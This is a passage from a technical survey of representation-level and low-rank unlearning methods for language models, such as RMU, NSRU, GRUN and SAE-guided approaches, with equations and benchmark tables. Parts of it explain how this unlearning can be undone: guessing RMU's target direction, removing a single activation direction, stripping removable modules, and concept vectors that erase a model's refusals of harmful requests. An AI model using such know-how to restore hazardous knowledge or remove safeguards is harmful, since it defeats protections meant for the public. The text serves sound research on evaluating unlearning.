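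‖(U + ΔUN)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖ΔUN‖².

Pushing the output as far as possible from a would have no minimum, much like gradient ascent. Pulling it towards −a does have one.

This target may be less specific than it seems. If δ is short compared with h, then −a is close to −h, and UUE mostly trains the model to reverse the whole representation, including grammar and topic. Its sample answers are consistent with this. For example, when asked where an invented author was born, the model replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace." A control run with −h as the target would show whether finding δ helps.

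Because the objective is quadratic, its minimum has a closed form:

ΔU = −(UH_F + A_F)H_Fᵀ N (H_F H_Fᵀ N + λI)⁻¹.

Suppose the forget set contains a single token, and let n = Nh be the part of its representation that lies in the permitted directions. The adapter makes a fraction ‖n‖²/(‖n‖² + λ) of the requested change, using an update of size ‖h + a‖ ‖n‖/(‖n‖² + λ). For example, suppose h + a has length 20, and λ and γ are both 0.01.

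| Length of n | Share of requested change made | Size of update | Upper bound on combined retained change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 19.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When n has length 1, a modest update is enough. At length 0.1, the adapter has to amplify a weak signal, so an update five times as large makes only half the change and could do five times as much damage. At length 0.01, the penalty on update size prevents almost all forgetting.

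UUE-L, the low-rank version, writes the update as QPN, where Q and P are thin trainable matrices found by alternating gradient descent. On Llama-2-7B, UUE adapts seven blocks and determines about 117 million entries. UUE-L at rank 32 determines 1.8 million, compared with about 80 million for ReGLU. Having fewer entries saves little time, though. In a test on Phi-1.5B, the closed-form step took only 5.5% of UUE's running time, and most of the rest was spent computing eigenvectors and targets, which both versions need.

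### UUE's results and ablations

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* cites ReGLU but doesn't include it in its experiments. The table lists UUE's log forget quality on TOFU beside the scores Xiao and colleagues reported for ReGLU with IHL. Values above −1.3 count as passing.

| Method | Phi-1.5B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Phi-1.5B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model in UUE's tests | −2.5 | −3.3 | −12.5 | −15.5 |
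| Best baseline in UUE's tests | −1.8 | −1.8 | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| UUE | −1.3 | −1.6 | −6.6 | −7.4 |
| UUE-L | −1.4 | −1.7 | −7.0 | −7.2 |
| ReGLU with IHL | −0.1 | −0.7 | −5.4 | −5.4 |

UUE passes only once, on Phi-1.5B's 1% set, with a p-value of 0.0541. ReGLU scores better in every column, but this is weak evidence that it forgets better, because different laboratories have obtained very different scores for the same method. The paper also reports p-values of 0.0415 and 0.0198 for UUE-L, which is puzzling because with 40 questions the only possible values in this range are 0.054, 0.029, 0.014 and 0.007. The reported values may be averages over several runs, although this isn't stated in the paper.

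The effect is clearer in the model's answers. On Phi-1.5B's 1% forget set, UUE lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the true answer, from 0.95 to 0.32, while overlap on retained questions fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. This reduced overlap on the forgotten questions below the retrained reference's 0.44. A model never trained on an author would usually still repeat some words from the question and get the form of the answer right. Reversing whole representations could destroy that ability along with the knowledge of the author.

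Removing the projector from UUE substantially reduced model utility and overlap on retained answers, and it also worsened forget quality. Changing γ had much less effect. With γ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, overlap on forgotten answers was 0.33, 0.32 and 0.32, and overlap on retained answers was 0.92, 0.92 and 0.91.

The position of the adapters mattered more. Placing them in blocks 1–6 instead of 10–15 reduced overlap on retained answers to 0.67. An exact constraint would protect the retain set in any block. Later blocks may have amplified the small changes that the projector allows, or the retained questions may use directions that the sample missed. If early activations are smaller, the same γ also constrains the update less there.

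### Null-space constrained LoRA

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, place a projector inside an ordinary LoRA adapter. Their method, NSRU, changes a layer by

ΔW = (α/r) B A P⊥,

where P⊥ removes the main retained directions from the layer's input. The change to an output is always computed from P⊥x, so, unlike in ReGLU, a retained input x with no component outside the protected directions doesn't respond at all.

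Putting the projector in the layer's computation also makes the constraint hold throughout training. A developer could instead project each gradient, but an optimiser that rescales each gradient entry separately can undo the projection. For instance, the gradient (1, −1) has no effect on the retained input (1, 1) because their product is 0. If the optimiser halves the second entry, the step becomes (1, −0.5) and the product becomes 0.5. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) addresses this by adapting the projection to the optimiser. NSRU and UUE-L avoid the problem because their projectors act on the input regardless of the trained matrices' values.

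But NSRU's "null space" is much larger than UUE's. For each layer, Ju and colleagues compute at most 128 leading directions from the retain set and protect enough of them to cover 90% of their total energy. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the update can therefore still use at least 3,968 directions. If a retained token's vector has length 10 and a tenth of its energy lies outside the protected directions, the adapter still receives a component of length about 3.2. The directions are also computed from only one vector per example, taken at the last token of the prompt on TOFU, so they may represent the other tokens poorly.

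The method also trains the model to refuse forget-set questions. For each question, another LLM writes a refusal that briefly explains why the question is off limits. Training raises the probability of this refusal, lowers the probability of the original answer by gradient ascent, and applies the ordinary loss to the retain set.

Ju and colleagues tested each part on TOFU's 5% set with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Extraction strength is the share of the original answer, counted from its end, that the model can still reproduce exactly.

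| Version | Extraction strength | Overlap on retained answers | Model utility | Log forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 | −12.2 |
| Full NSRU | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | −5.9 |
| Without projection | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.61 | −116.1 |
| Without retain loss | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −118.7 |
| Without suppressing the original answer | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.63 | −11.5 |
| NPO baseline | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.10 | −1.1 |

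The projection helps preserve the model, but most of the preservation comes from the retain loss. With the projection and no retain loss, utility falls to zero. The directions left open to updates still carry retained energy, so gradient ascent along them can do a lot of damage. The version that doesn't suppress the original answer gives the desired refusals, but most of the original text remains extractable.

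NSRU fails the forget-quality test, while NPO passes but leaves the model almost useless. NSRU's low score isn't surprising, because it aims to refuse, whereas the retrained reference makes up answers. The lowest p-value the paper lists for both forget sets is 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, the minimum possible with 200 questions. The 10% set has 400 questions, which would put the minimum around 10⁻²³⁹, so the paper's 10% scores may come from only 200 questions.

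On WMDP, three approaches have results for Zephyr-7B.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGLU with GD | 41.8% | 28.4% | not given | at least 95% of original |
| UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 60.8% | 48.7% |
| UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| NSRU | 27.3% | 27.7% | 57.7% | 56.5% (biology), 57.5% (cybersecurity) |

UUE-L's average on the hazardous questions, 34.5%, is about the same as ReGLU's 35.1%, but UUE-L cut MMLU accuracy by almost a fifth. In its favour, UUE-L seems to have removed both subjects from one model, whereas ReGLU and NSRU used a separate model for each. The UUE team also says that its MMLU average focuses on subjects close to the hazardous ones, where damage is most likely. UUE did less harm to a larger model, Yi-34B-Chat, where MMLU accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.0% while accuracy on the hazardous biology questions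 fell from 75.3% to 45.2%.

NSRU has by far the best results, but its training may resemble the test more closely. WMDP's forget set consists of documents, while NSRU needs questions with undesired and safe answers, and the main text doesn't give the source of those questions. If they looked like WMDP's questions, the model may have learned to answer questions in that format badly. The baselines are also weak. Ju and colleagues' run of RMU left the model with 23% on MMLU, which is below chance, although Li and colleagues kept 57% with the same method and model.

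### When retained and forgotten knowledge overlap

Every method of this kind needs the forget set to use directions that the retain set mostly doesn't. A strict constraint prevents forgetting when the two overlap. In UUE, if NH_F = 0, no permitted update can change any forget-set representation. A looser constraint admits directions that retained tokens also use, so the update can damage retained knowledge. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes its null-space threshold to allow forgetting, and reports utility losses of 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE.

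The clearest numbers come from an earlier method that works on weights instead of activations. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, train a low-rank matrix for the task to forget, T_f, and another for a similar task to retain, T_r, in each adapted layer. They then remove from each singular vector v of T_f its components along the singular vectors uⱼ of T_r:

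v′ = v − Σⱼ (v · uⱼ)uⱼ,

where every uⱼ has length one. If v = (0.8, 0.6) and the only retained vector is (1, 0), then v′ = (0, 0.6). UNLEARN rebuilds the task matrix from these trimmed vectors and subtracts it from the model's weights.

Lizzo and Heck tried this on Llama-2-70B with two related skills, basic arithmetic and the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark.

| Target | Separation from the other skill | Word problems | Arithmetic |
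|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.3% | 99.1% |
| Word problems | No | 1.7% | 63.3% |
| Word problems | Yes | 8.7% | 95.6% |
| Arithmetic | No | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 46.1% | 82.5% |

With separation, UNLEARN can remove word problems and preserve arithmetic, but it can't do the reverse. Lizzo and Heck explain that the arithmetic subspace probably lies inside the one for word problems, which makes sense because word problems require arithmetic. Once the method has removed the shared part from the arithmetic subspace, it has little left to subtract.

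*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) writes the removal step with an adjustable setting:

W′ = W − αT_f′ − (1 − α)T_f.

The two arithmetic rows in the table show the extremes: at α = 1, the method subtracts only the separated matrix T_f′, and at α = 0, it subtracts the whole task matrix. An intermediate value might be a better compromise, but if solving word problems requires arithmetic, no value of α can remove arithmetic and fully keep the ability to solve word problems.

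UNLEARN also doesn't explain why its task matrices should line up with the pretrained model's weights. The matrices come from a network with random starting weights, trained one layer at a time, and two networks trained separately can do the same task with their internal directions arranged differently. The follow-up paper describes the matrices as the result of LoRA fine-tuning, which would avoid the problem.

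### A cheaper decomposition and a surprising result

Repeated matrix decompositions make projection methods harder to use on large models. *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) replaces the singular value decomposition in UNLEARN with pivoted QR, which builds a set of perpendicular directions by repeatedly choosing the column with the largest part not yet covered by earlier choices. This cut CPU decomposition time for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 278 to 92 seconds, and the saving was 65–68% across the matrix sizes tested.

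The saving may matter less than it appears. In the text experiments, each task matrix is a rank-4 product of two thin LoRA factors, so a developer can compute its singular vectors from the factors without decomposing a full matrix. Lizzo and Heck's timings also exclude training the task matrices, which is the same for both methods.

On TOFU's 10% forget set, QR-Erase reached a forget quality (a p-value) of 0.24 and UNLEARN reached 0.26, so QR-Erase forgets almost as well with a decomposition that takes less compute. Both values are well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Model utility fell slightly from the original 0.62, to 0.59 with QR-Erase and 0.60 with UNLEARN. ReGLU's best forget quality on a set of this size was about 0.08, although that was with the older Llama-2-7B.

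Editing fewer layers made the larger difference. Lizzo and Heck subtract the task matrix only in layers where its size is above average. On Llama-3-70B, applying QR-Erase to all layers lowered arithmetic accuracy from 99.5% to 81.3%. Applying it only to the selected layers lowered arithmetic accuracy to 20.3%, while accuracy on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, fell only from 50.5% to 48.1%. If this result holds up, arithmetic and harder mathematics overlap in some layers and are separable in others, so selecting layers would partly avoid the overlap limit.

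The result is hard to explain, though. According to the paper's equations, the localised version makes the same subtraction in the selected layers and skips the others. Skipping edits could easily reduce damage to other skills, but it should normally reduce forgetting too. UNLEARN shows the same large change, from 82.8% to 20.1%. Either the edits in the other layers somehow restored arithmetic, or the two runs differed in another way. Adding the skipped layers back one at a time would help find the cause.

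### Successive deletion requests

A developer may receive many deletion requests over time, and later updates can interfere with earlier ones. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) keep each new adapter out of the input directions that previous adapters used. They tested this only on small image classifiers, so it's unknown how well it works for language models.

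After 30 unlearning requests on the CIFAR-100 image dataset, summing unconstrained adapters reduced accuracy on the retained classes from 60.4% to 12.7%. Orthogonal adapters kept it at 58.1%, largely because they removed less of what the model was meant to forget. The model still correctly classified 53.8% of the images it was meant to forget, up from 33.8% after five requests.

The adapted layer has 64 inputs and each adapter has rank 4, so 16 fully separate adapters would use up all 64 dimensions. The researchers found that the number of free dimensions stopped falling at about 23, around the sixteenth request. A language-model layer with 4,096 inputs would have room for 128 separate rank-32 adapters, or fewer if some directions have to be protected for retained knowledge.

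### How much can a retain sample represent?

A null-space method treats any direction missing from its retain sample as free to change. If a developer uses 500 retained tokens in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,596 directions appear unused, even though other text may use them. More tokens help only if they are varied. The constraint also concentrates the update in the directions that the sample uses least. If the sample comes from Wikipedia, a language or medical specialty that rarely appears there may depend on those directions.

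The UUE team tested this by reducing the number of Wikipedia examples in its retain set. Retained performance stayed stable at first and fell when the sample became very small. This is some evidence that a moderate sample is enough for TOFU, but the result may reflect a looser constraint as well as reduced coverage. Fewer examples shrink every eigenvalue of H_R H_Rᵀ, so more directions pass at a fixed γ. Dividing H_R H_Rᵀ by the number of tokens would separate the two effects. The test also doesn't measure what happens to knowledge that its retained questions don't cover.

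As in Li and colleagues' run, NSRU did the most damage to retained knowledge closely related to the knowledge it targeted. After it removed cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 57.5%, but accuracy on the harmless subjects closest to cybersecurity fell from 55.3% to 52.3%.

A developer could check for such risks before training. Ju and colleagues define the null-space energy of an input as ‖P⊥h‖², the squared length of the part that the adapter can respond to. Dividing it by ‖h‖² gives a share that the developer can compare across code, foreign languages, medical text and the forget set. For example, if code has 40% of its energy in the open directions and Wikipedia has 5%, code is at greater risk and belongs in the retain sample. If the forget set's share is no higher than that of the text to be kept, the projection can do little to separate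 the two. The main results for UUE and NSRU don't include these shares.

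## Can the forgetting objective be defined on representations instead of outputs?

ReGLU and NSRU use representations to restrict an update, but still train it with a loss on the model's outputs. UUE goes further by giving the adapter a target vector for every forget-set token. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP in 2024, is an older and simpler version of that idea. Its loss depends only on the activations leaving one block of the model.

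Write M(t) for that block's output at token t in the model under training, and M₀(t) for the same output in a frozen copy of the original. RMU has two loss terms,

L_forget = E_forget‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = E_retain‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²,

and minimises L_forget + αL_retain. The vector u has length one. The developer draws it at random before training and then keeps it fixed, while the scale c determines how long the target vector is. The forget term pulls every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point, and the retain term holds ordinary tokens where they were. Both are squared distances, so the loss can't fall below zero.

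Suppose c = 6.5 and u = (0.6, 0.8), so the target is (3.9, 5.2). A forget-set token at (1, 1) has a forget loss of 2.9² + 4.2² = 26.05. If a retained token has drifted from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1), the squared distance it moved is only 0.01, but with a typical α of 1,200, the drift adds 12 to the total loss.

Li and colleagues collected retain sets of harmless text on biology and computing, but RMU worked better with Wikitext because training on text too close to the forget set restored the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. Using Wikitext leaves harmless knowledge close to the target with little protection, which is consistent with the drop in virology and computer security scores they measured.

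They found that training the chosen block and the two before it was enough. Zephyr-7B has 32 blocks, so at most about 9% of its weights change. This makes RMU parameter-efficient, though it doesn't restrict the update to each trained matrix to low rank. ReGLU instead modifies every block, using adapters that amount to 1.2% of the model.

The table gives Li and colleagues' scores before and after RMU. MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

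| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU's average accuracy on the two hazardous subjects is 29.7%, compared with 35.1% for ReGLU's best result two years later. RMU also removes both subjects from a single model, by alternating between biology and cybersecurity updates, and keeps 98% of the original MMLU accuracy. ReGLU's baselines don't include RMU, which matters because RMU appears stronger on WMDP. However, different teams ran the two methods, and RMU is sensitive to its settings, which may explain Ju and colleagues' poor results with it.

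### Matching the scale to the block

RMU is sensitive to the setting c. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every block from 3 to 31, with c fixed at 6.5. It worked well at blocks 3 to 10 and poorly after that. In the early blocks, forget-set representations started out shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the middle and later blocks, they were already longer than 6.5, their length stayed the same, and the forget loss never converged.

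A likely reason is that adding a vector is easier than cancelling one. Suppose a representation is perpendicular to u and training adds 6.5u to it. If the representation has length 2, the result points almost entirely along u, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. If it has length 50, the cosine similarity is 0.13, and later blocks receive nearly the same direction as before. To reach the target, the three trained blocks would then have to cancel almost everything that earlier blocks added to the residual stream, and do so only for forget-set text.

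Dang and colleagues also offer a derivation, but it is less convincing than their experiment. They treat unlearning as choosing c to minimise the difference between a later block's output on the target vector and its output on the original representation. Minimising that difference would give the least disruptive value of c, but RMU is meant to disrupt those outputs.

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed scale with a multiple of the original representation's length:

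L_forget = E_forget‖M(x) − β‖M₀(x)‖u‖².

Dang and colleagues tried β values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 and chose 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original representation in any block. If the original representation is perpendicular to u, adding a vector of that length along u gives a sum whose cosine with u is 0.98, regardless of the representation's length. The developer still has to tune β, but can use one value for every block.

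Averaged over blocks 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by 15.6 points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6 points more. The benefit is less clear at block 7, where RMU already worked. Biology accuracy fell from 28.8% to 23.7% and cybersecurity accuracy from 28.8% to 26.5%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. Dang and colleagues had found that a larger c lowers all these scores in ordinary RMU, so the adaptive rule may amount to a larger c at this block. Its main value is that the developer can choose the block freely.

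### Rerouting through a low-rank adapter

RMU prescribes a destination for the forget-set representations. Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), requires only that they leave their original direction. Zou and colleagues designed it to interrupt harmful answers, and they train it through LoRA. For harmful text, the loss is

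max(0, cos(M(t), M₀(t))),

and for ordinary text it is the distance between M(t) and M₀(t), much as in RMU. If the original representation is (1, 0) and the new one is (3, 3), the cosine is 0.71. At (0, 5) it is zero and the pressure stops, so training has no reason to push on towards the opposite vector, (−1, 0). Because the cosine ignores length, there is no scale to fit to the block. LoRA also saves memory here, because switching the adapter off turns the model back into the original, which supplies M₀(t) without a second copy.

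This loss doesn't specify which way a representation should move, and a 4,096-dimensional representation has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to it. But a low-rank adapter can move a layer's outputs only along a few directions, and the simplest way to lower the cosine for many tokens may be to add the same large vector to all of them. Adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the original lowers the cosine to 0.10. If the adapter did this, rerouting would end up close to RMU's solution, even though nobody specified u.

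### A gate that recognises the forget set

RMU and rerouting leave it to the trained weights to tell forget-set text from other text. GRUN (Gated Representation UNlearning), from Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, gives that job to a separate component. It freezes every original weight and inserts a small module that changes a representation h to

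h′ = h + g(h)·Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

R and W each have r rows and as many columns as h has entries. Rh gives the components of h along r directions, Wh + b gives the values that should replace them, and Rᵀ turns the difference back into a change to h. This is an existing technique called representation fine-tuning, to which Ren and colleagues add the gate g(h), a small classifier with an output between 0 and 1. For example, if R = (1, 0), h = (3, 1) and the replacement value is −2, a gate value of 1 changes h to (−2, 1), while a gate value of 0.02 changes it only to (2.9, 1).

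A classification loss trains the gate towards 1 on the forget set and towards 0 on the retain set. The rest of the loss can be GD, NPO, RMU's loss or one that teaches the model to answer "I don't know" (IDK). The module acts only on the last token of the prompt, at the last, seventh-from-last and twelfth-from-last blocks.

At rank 4 on Llama-3.1-8B, this comes to about 110,000 trained weights, or 0.001% of the model. On Mistral-7B it comes to about 3 million, or 0.045%, because the gate there is a three-layer network instead of a linear one. Fewer than 100,000 of those weights still go to editing the representation, so nearly all of them are in the gate, which recognises the forget set.

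Ren and colleagues compared GRUN with LoRA at the same rank on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are ROUGE-L overlap with the true answers. "Other questions" is the average score on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts.

| Loss | LoRA, forgotten questions | LoRA, other questions | GRUN, forgotten questions | GRUN, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.375 | 0.623 | 0.000 | 0.840 |
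| NPO | 0.255 | 0.886 | 0.020 | 0.896 |
| IDK | 0.054 | 0.782 | 0.021 | 0.915 |

GRUN does better in every row, and it trains faster because gradients pass through only the last few blocks. With GD on the 5% set, training took 0.02 GPU hours, compared with 3.19 for full fine-tuning. However, as with UUE, the overlap on forgotten questions is probably well below the retrained reference's. GRUN's scores show that the answers are gone, but not that the model resembles one that never learned them.

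The WMDP results, with RMU's loss, are mixed.

| Model and method | Biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 69.6% | 41.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 49.4% | 33.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU with GRUN | 37.2% | 29.3% | 57.7% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 66.8% | 43.7% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 25.6% | 25.2% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU with GRUN | 29.3% | 27.8% | 53.5% |

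GRUN forgets much more than ordinary RMU on Llama and slightly less on Mistral. In an ablation on TOFU, representation fine-tuning without the gate kept more utility than full fine-tuning but forgot less. Adding the gate improved forgetting, and training the gate with its own loss improved both forgetting and utility. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the explicit recognition step.

Unlike a LoRA adapter, GRUN can't be merged into the original weights, because the change it makes is a nonlinear function of h. Anyone who has the files can therefore remove the module.

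### Using features to define "unknown"

A random target has no connection with forgetting. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises earlier representation-level methods on these grounds, because they perturb activations without regard to the features that carry the knowledge. Sparse autoencoders offer one way to find such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a representation h from a much longer list of numbers,

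a(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

where σ sets most of the entries to zero. Each entry is a feature, and many features turn out to correspond to recognisable concepts. Since there are more features than dimensions in h, the list can in principle separate concepts that superposition has packed together.

Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use features to make a model treat a famous person as someone it has never heard of. They pass two lists of names through the original model, one of people it knows and one of people it can't know, such as TOFU's invented authors. For each feature they compute

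s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

Features with s above 0.4 mark known people, and those below −0.4 mark unknown people. For example, a feature that fires on 70% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.6, so it marks known people. Like ReGLU's comparison of energies, s measures a difference between two datasets, but it uses how often a feature is active instead of how strongly, so it should depend less on the scale of the activations.

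Training then moves the target's name from the first pattern to the second. If z is a feature's value before σ, the loss is

Σ_known max(z + c, 0) + Σ_unknown max(−z + c, 0).

With c = 1, a known-person feature with a value of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and an unknown-person feature with a value of −2 adds 3. The loss reaches zero once the first falls to −1 and the second rises to 1. RMU specifies all 4,096 entries of its target, whereas this loss constrains only the selected features. Yamashita and colleagues apply the loss to the last token of the person's name, at one randomly chosen block at a time, because training every block together was unstable.

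They tested the method on questions about 100 of the 200 real public figures in the RWKU benchmark. The forget score averages accuracy on fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial prompts. For every method, they stopped training before the retain score fell by more than 10%.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, forget | Llama-3.1-8B, retain | Gemma-2-9B, forget | Gemma-2-9B, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
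| Original model | 81.1% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Gradient ascent, last token of name | 65.5% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 83.2% |
| NPO, sentences | 69.3% | 83.7% | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| RMU, sentences | 79.2% | 83.9% | 74.2% | 81.4% |
| RMU, last token of name | 56.9% | 83.8% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Feature guidance | 46.8% | 83.5% | 57.1% | 82.2% |

Feature guidance produces the most forgetting on both models. On Llama, though, much of the improvement doesn't require features. Training RMU on the last token of the name instead of on sentences lowered its forget score by 22 points, and feature guidance lowered the score by another 10. Switching to the last token did not improve RMU on Gemma, so the features matter more there. The forget scores are still high. Llama correctly answers nearly half of the probes about a forgotten person and 56% of the adversarial ones.

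Yamashita and colleagues then checked whether the activations still encoded the facts. At each block, they converted the representation of the name's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 were related to the person. Gradient ascent barely changed that count, while their method lowered it substantially in the middle and later blocks. This is better evidence than the matching change in the selected features, because the loss trains those features directly. But they measured this on models trained until the forget score reached zero or the epochs ran out, so the result doesn't describe the usable models in the table.

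The method also trains only on the name. A model could learn to treat "Stephen King" as an unknown name but keep all its knowledge of his novels, which questions about their titles or characters could still retrieve. Questions that describe the person without naming him would test for this.

Another line of research suppresses features tied to a subject. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) holds selected features at fixed values when set conditions are met, and tests this on WMDP's biology questions. It criticizes RMU for making weight changes that nobody can interpret and for needing gradients over both datasets. But clamping acts on activations, so the developer has to run it alongside the model and an attacker can skip it.

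*CRISP* (2025) trains a low-rank adapter to suppress autoencoder features. At several chosen blocks, it selects features that are more active on a target corpus than on a retain corpus, and the adapter learns to reduce their activation on the target corpus. The autoencoder supplies the training signal, since its encoder determines how a change in h changes each feature. After merging the adapter, the developer no longer needs the autoencoder. Features shared by both corpora stay active, so the method depends on the autoencoder having separated the hazardous concept from related harmless ones.

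### The target vector affects other text

If the target doesn't have to be random, the developer can choose one that represents a concept. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond forgetting* with truthfulness, refusal and other concepts. To find a concept vector v, they train a linear classifier to tell apart the representations of two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and scale its weights to length one. One version of their loss replaces RMU's target with M₀(t) + c·v, which adds the concept to the forget-set representation. The other uses M₀(t) − c(M₀(t)·v)v, which removes the concept's component when c = 1. The retain term is the same as in RMU, with Wikitext as the retain set.

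Both versions lowered WMDP accuracy, and both changed how the model handled text that had nothing to do with WMDP.

| Model | Change to forget-set representations | Behaviour measured | Behaviour | WMDP average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Add truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, single answer | 39.0% → 44.9% | 54.4% → 28.2% | 58.4% → 54.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | Add "name the capital" | Capitals given without an instruction | 24.6% → 69.0% | 54.4% → 27.4% | 58.4% → 54.8% |
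| Llama-3-8B | Add refusal | Refusals of harmless requests | 3.8% → 100% | 58.7% → 31.8% | 63.8% → 62.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Remove refusal | Refusals of harmful requests | 98.1% → 1.9% | 58.7% → 38.4% | 63.8% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Add "five worked examples" | GSM8K problems solved without examples | 10.1% → 47.2% | 64.4% → 41.6% | 71.8% → 58.7% |

The Llama-3-8B model that refuses every harmless request is the most troubling case. It is useless as an assistant, but the unlearning counts as successful by the usual measures because the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. MMLU doesn't test whether a model will carry out an ordinary instruction. A developer could also remove a model's refusals, by accident or on purpose, in what is described as safety training.

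These effects also show that misdirection alters representations outside the forget set, since the answers to questions about capital cities changed too. The retain term protects text that resembles Wikitext, and a short question or instruction evidently differs enough that training adds some of the vector to its representations. Null-space methods have the same weakness when their retain sample is too narrow.

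A random target seems safer but can still damage a model. A uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of at most 0.05 with any given concept vector about 99% of the time, and most of the random controls behaved much like the original model. In the one exception, Mistral-7B trained with a random vector correctly labelled only 6.1% of positive film reviews, down from 89.8%, and gave 93.2% of them an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative".

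The random vector must also stay fixed. When Dang and colleagues drew a new one at every step, the WMDP average fell only to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% with a fixed vector, and the representations still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals. A squared loss pulls representations towards the average of their targets, and random vectors added in all directions average to zero.

### Is a displaced representation an erased one?

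Applied at block 7 of Zephyr-7B, RMU changes only blocks 5 to 7 and leaves the 24 later blocks as they were. Given the original model's block-7 representations of a hazardous question, those later blocks would produce the original answer. Any knowledge stored in them is still there, and RMU has only corrupted the input that would retrieve it. GRUN changes none of the original weights. The argument doesn't directly apply to methods that train many blocks, such as feature guidance.

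The 2024 analysis by Dang and colleagues helps explain why spoiled input can look like forgetting. If every hazardous token ends up near c·u, the later blocks receive almost no information about the question, and the model gives low scores even to the tokens it does produce. The same effect hinders attacks that use gradients to search for a jailbreak prompt, because changing a word barely changes the representation, but this isn't evidence that the answer is missing. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, reports that removing a single direction from the activations restores much but not all of the hazardous knowledge.

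RMU's direction may also be easy to guess. Li and colleagues draw each entry of u between 0 and 1 and then scale u to length one, so all its entries are positive. On average, three quarters of the target's squared length then lies along the vector whose entries are all equal, which an attacker can write down without inspecting the model.

Losses on outputs can also displace representations. Ren and colleagues used GD and NPO to unlearn part of TOFU, then plotted the models' representations of forgotten, retained and never-seen questions. The three groups overlapped before unlearning. Afterwards, the forgotten questions lay far from both other groups, whereas a model with no trace of them would have placed them among the never-seen ones. The models also became worse at answering an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, when a forgotten question was appended to it. They had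 evidently learned to treat the forgotten material as a signal to answer poorly. Yamashita and colleagues respond directly to this problem, at least for the representation of a name, by choosing unknown people as the target.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues concede that their two losses may only mask knowledge. They say they never claimed to erase it and wanted to show how the target vector shapes behaviour, an effect a developer could use to make an unlearned model more truthful. They recommend documenting the forget set, the retain set and the target concept for review before deployment.

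A stronger defence is that masking may be enough for some threats. Li and colleagues' question-answering tests assume an attacker who reaches the model through an API and sees only its output tokens and logits. This attacker can't restore the original activations or edit the three trained blocks, so it matters little whether the knowledge is erased or only masked, if no prompt brings it back. The defence fails for a model with public weights, because an attacker can then restore the activations and edit the blocks.

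## How does low-rank unlearning compare with full fine-tuning?

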